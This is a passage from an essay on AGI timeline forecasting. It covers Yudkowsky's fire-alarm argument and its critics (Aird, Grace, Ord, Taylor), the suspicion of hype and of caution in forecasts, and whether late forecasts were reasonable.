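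Yudkowsky acknowledged that the prediction had not yet failed. He cared more about the silence, because people with a real model of the next thirty years of progress should have been able to say something about the next two. This is a good argument against anyone who was sure that AGI was far away. It is weaker against those who only thought it likely, because uncertainty about the next two years doesn't make an early date probable.

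### Wright and Fermi

The essay's historical examples come from aviation and nuclear physics. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and in 1942 he produced one in Chicago. Since inventors have been this wrong about their own inventions, other people's confidence that a technology is decades away seems to be very weak evidence that it is.

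Michael Aird checked these stories in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020) and found them less clear than they look. The evidence for Wright's remark is a speech he gave in 1908, when he had good reason to make his success sound surprising. Even if he did say it, he may only have been venting his frustration to his brother. When asked at the time what he meant by "remote possibility", Fermi said ten percent, so his forecast wasn't wrong just because the event happened.

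Aird's more serious objection is that people remember these forecasts because the technology arrived. If scientists had made a thousand confident statements that some invention was impossible or far away, and 99 percent of them were right, an essayist could still choose from ten spectacular failures. The examples would look much the same if the experts had nearly always been wrong, so they can't show how often experts are wrong. People have also predicted technologies too early. Yudkowsky himself once expected molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, by 2010, and many forecasts for laboratory-grown meat were too optimistic.

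One reader of Aird's article replied that Yudkowsky's conclusion held even if Fermi had meant ten percent. If scientists say "remote" when they mean a ten percent chance, their listeners can't tell a negligible danger from one that calls for preparation. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who was in the room, told Fermi that ten percent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

Part of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the examples. He said that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same to an expert fifty years before a breakthrough as it does two years before, not that breakthroughs always come soon after experts call them distant. A few true stories are enough to show that experts can call a breakthrough distant shortly before it happens, but they don't show that AI was such a case.

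### Do people wait for alarms?

In a reply on the AI Impacts website, Katja Grace (2021) tentatively accepted that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but rejected the rest of the explanation. Grace pointed out that people often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. When a Woolworths shop caught fire in 1979, all ten people who died had been in its restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving.

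Grace thought that when people do leave, it is often because someone in authority has told them to, the noise is unbearable, or the alarm gives them an excuse that does not depend on their own judgement. Smaller things can also provide an excuse. Asking "have you seen GPT-3?" is less socially risky than saying "AI seems scary to me".

Outside the laboratory, concern usually grows gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees, and a third goes to look. According to Grace, societies came to act on the ozone layer and the risks of recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) in roughly this way. In both cases a few scientists worried first, others investigated or objected, and restrictions followed without any single event convincing everybody. Critics answered that societies had often acted too late, as with Covid. That objection is fair, but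 it also suggests that people can respond badly to a danger even when the signs are unmistakable.

The record since 2017 gives each of them some support. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that AI has reached the milestones people proposed as alarms, but most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent. It adds that some saw ChatGPT as a partial alarm, because public awareness rose and more people turned to AI safety. The AI Impacts surveys are consistent with this. Researchers hardly changed their forecast date for machines that can do every task until after ChatGPT came out, and then moved it much earlier.

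Social pressure may explain part of this jump, but researchers had also learned more about what the models could do. GPT-4, which came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, was much more capable than GPT-3, and people may learn more from using a product for a month than from a graph in a paper. Social pressure is a plausible factor because the scaling laws and GPT-3 had been public for more than two years when ChatGPT came out, and much of what changed was that everyone could now see what such models did.

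People may have hidden their belief that advanced AI was coming soon, or they may never have formed it. Yudkowsky stressed embarrassment, which would make people say less in public than they thought in private. Latané and Darley preferred a different explanation, that people see others staying calm and conclude there is no danger. Researchers answered the AI Impacts surveys in private, so fear of looking foolish in front of colleagues can hardly explain their late dates. They probably believed those dates, perhaps partly because their colleagues seemed unconcerned. Most of the public cannot judge AI research for itself and relies on what experts appear to think, so the same calm would have spread to newspapers and ministries.

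Yudkowsky also predicted that saying "ten years" might become acceptable only very shortly before AGI. By 2025, people known for long timelines were saying ten or twenty years. His prediction will hold if AGI arrives in 2027, but it will be quite wrong if AGI takes until 2045.

### What people hear when a forecaster names a year

Even someone who trusts a forecaster may misunderstand the forecast. For example, a forecast might give AGI a 10 percent chance by 2035 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. If a journalist reports this as "AGI by 2050", an official who reads the article may conclude that there is nothing to prepare for until the 2040s. The article has left out the 10 percent chance by 2035, which should have worried the official. The White House report of 2016 made this mistake when it described a survey median 24 years away as "at least decades".

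Toby Ord argued in a 2026 essay for Forethought that forecasters should stop giving single years. He thinks most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the thing hasn't happened, not as the median that academics may have in mind. He also thinks they would take "four years" to mean between three and five. When Kokotajlo's median was four years away, his range was far wider. His forecast gave 28 percent to the current American presidential term, 35 percent to the next, 13 percent to the one after that and 24 percent to everything later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

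Ord recommends "broad timelines", forecasts that spread their probability over many years. He argues that well-informed people disagree, so nobody should be sure that the others are wrong, and that most of them are unsure themselves. Every forecast in a set that Epoch AI collected in 2023 had at least fifty years between its 10 percent and 90 percent dates. Much of the public quarrel may therefore be about emphasis, since the same forecast can support both the claim that AI could transform the world within a few years and the claim that it will more likely take ten or twenty.

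Mishearing a forecast can also make people act as though AI were certain to come soon. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at only one in five, so the book would keep about 80 percent of its expected value.

Listeners may take a broad forecast as permission to believe what they like. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, and carries on as normal because the experts also consider it credible that it won't. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes the same error, in which people reason that because nobody can predict what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander says that people argued this way about AI timelines for years, and that when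 nobody knows when something will come, it sometimes comes soon. It may equally come late, so uncertainty alone doesn't support an early date either.

Ord gives an 80 percent chance that transformative AI will take between 3 and 100 years to arrive. Very little could contradict such a forecast, though it does commit him to only about a 10 percent chance of arrival within three years. His argument from expert disagreement also assumes that the experts are about equally well informed, but some have seen much more than others of what AI companies are doing.

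### The suspicion of hype

Even people who understood the forecasts could distrust those who made them. "The AI Timelines Scam", a 2019 essay by former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, begins with an unnamed organisation that expected AGI within about twenty years. The organisation kept many of its reasons secret, saying they might help someone build AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this a very good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

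Taylor argued that money and status push forecasts towards early dates, because a project attracts more funding if its goal seems close. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted a simulated human brain within ten years, and the European Union later gave his project 1.3 billion euros, by Taylor's estimate. No such simulation existed in 2019. Fear of a rival also attracts funding. In 1982 Japan began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers, and the American government and industry responded with large programmes of their own. The Japanese project fell far short of its goals. Some American computer scientists later said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to get more research funding.

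According to Taylor, AI researchers also punished their critics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said that after he attacked AI research in 1965, his MIT colleagues working in the field "dared not be seen having lunch with me". When Gary Marcus pointed out the limits of deep learning, researchers complained that he offered no alternative or should have gone through scientific conferences. If nobody could criticise one route to AGI without proposing another, the public would hear only from optimists. Taylor did not think most people were lying, and did not rule out AGI within twenty years.

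Some readers of the essay objected that "scam" is the wrong word for honest people with unconscious biases. Another objection was that many people with short timelines worked at non-profits, which had no product to sell, though someone replied that think tanks and universities also gain when people believe they need guidance about a dangerous technology. One commenter argued that most of the pressure in AI research favoured long timelines, because many researchers remembered the AI winters, feared losing money and credibility when the excitement ended, and thought a distant date sounded more scientific. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks had all said publicly that AGI was far off.

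A speaker's motive affects how strongly a statement counts as evidence, but it doesn't show that the statement is false. Suppose the head of an AI company would say "AGI is coming soon" with 95 percent probability if it were true, and with 90 percent probability if it were not. Someone who gave an early date a 30 percent chance should raise that to about 31 percent after hearing the statement. Because the statement is nearly worthless as evidence, the listener should look for better evidence. Many doubters instead treated the hype as a reason to expect AGI later, which would make sense only if company leaders were less likely to say "soon" when it was true than when it was false.

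Taylor similarly wrote about incentives and left the technical arguments largely to others, because she saw little merit in the case for AGI coming soon. The next few years counted against that judgement, at least on progress short of AGI. Six years later, one participant in the discussion wrote that they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact, and that the boosters of 2019 had been right about the direction, even if their arguments were bad.

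### The suspicion of caution

The opposite charge is that respectable forecasters adjusted their results towards later dates. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had shaped Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast. The commenter thought the same might be true of a report by Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, that gave AI only a 5 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Both researchers later revised their estimates in the direction opinion was moving.

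Alexander replied that Cotra's date would have been much too late even if she had rounded her figure for algorithmic progress up instead of down. This is a good defence of that input, but not of the others. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten had often tried to correct forecasts by guessing at the forecaster's motives, and had found this easy to justify but actively misleading. According to Astral Codex Ten, critics accused forecasters like Cotra of building hype, trying to frighten people, putting AGI too far away for anyone to check, and putting it close enough for the forecasters themselves to live forever. Since a motive can be found for either an early or a late date, guessing at motives doesn't help correct the forecast.

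Forecasts scored against outcomes are a better test of bias, because a shared bias should push the errors in one direction. Since 2021, superforecasters and academic experts have mostly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, programming and revenue, while company leaders have slightly overestimated it. This pattern fits the charges of hype in the companies and caution almost everywhere else, though the underestimates could also reflect an honest failure to grasp how fast steady doubling adds up. In either case, anyone who discounted all forecasts for hype after 2021 adjusted most of them in the wrong direction.

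### Was a late date reasonable?

Much of the best case for the doubters rests on the evidence available at the time. In 2016, no one had measured how a language model's abilities depended on computing power. As late as 2020, the best published growth rates implied that advanced AI would arrive in the 2040s. Surveyed experts gave dates around 2060, and an outsider would have needed a reason to believe Legg over several hundred of his colleagues.

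Yudkowsky's own essay contains another argument for discounting the warnings. People can't tell in advance which tasks need general intelligence and which a machine can do with a simple trick, so the first impressive tasks AI manages will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world learned more about chess than about AGI. A sensible observer who had seen this happen several times would be suspicious of the next success, and AlphaGo's victory in 2016 could have been one more case. Yudkowsky thought it was not, because its methods were more general, but he granted that others could reasonably disagree.

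The doubters' dates may also still prove right. No system matches people at everything, and a forecast of 2045 has not failed.

The people who discounted the warnings can be faulted less for their median forecast than for how they acted on it. A median of 2060 is compatible with a 10 percent chance by 2025, which is what researchers collectively gave in 2016. That was enough to justify some preparation, as Rabi had told Fermi. Even if a late date is correct, it doesn't excuse inaction. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers learn that an alien spaceship will land in 30 years and nobody would wait 25 years to respond.

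The defence also gets weaker with time. In 2016 the doubters lacked data, but by the summer of 2022 they had the scaling laws, GPT-3 and Minerva's record score in mathematics. The superforecasters who overlooked that score had plenty of evidence. Researchers who kept their forecast near 2060 that summer had less excuse than the superforecasters, because the work was in their own field.

Yudkowsky proposed that people who sincerely expected AGI to arrive late spend a couple of hours every six months working out their best plan for making it safe, assuming it would resemble current technology. They would then publish the plan, even if it embarrassed them. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 could have done this from 2017 onwards without changing their mind about the date.
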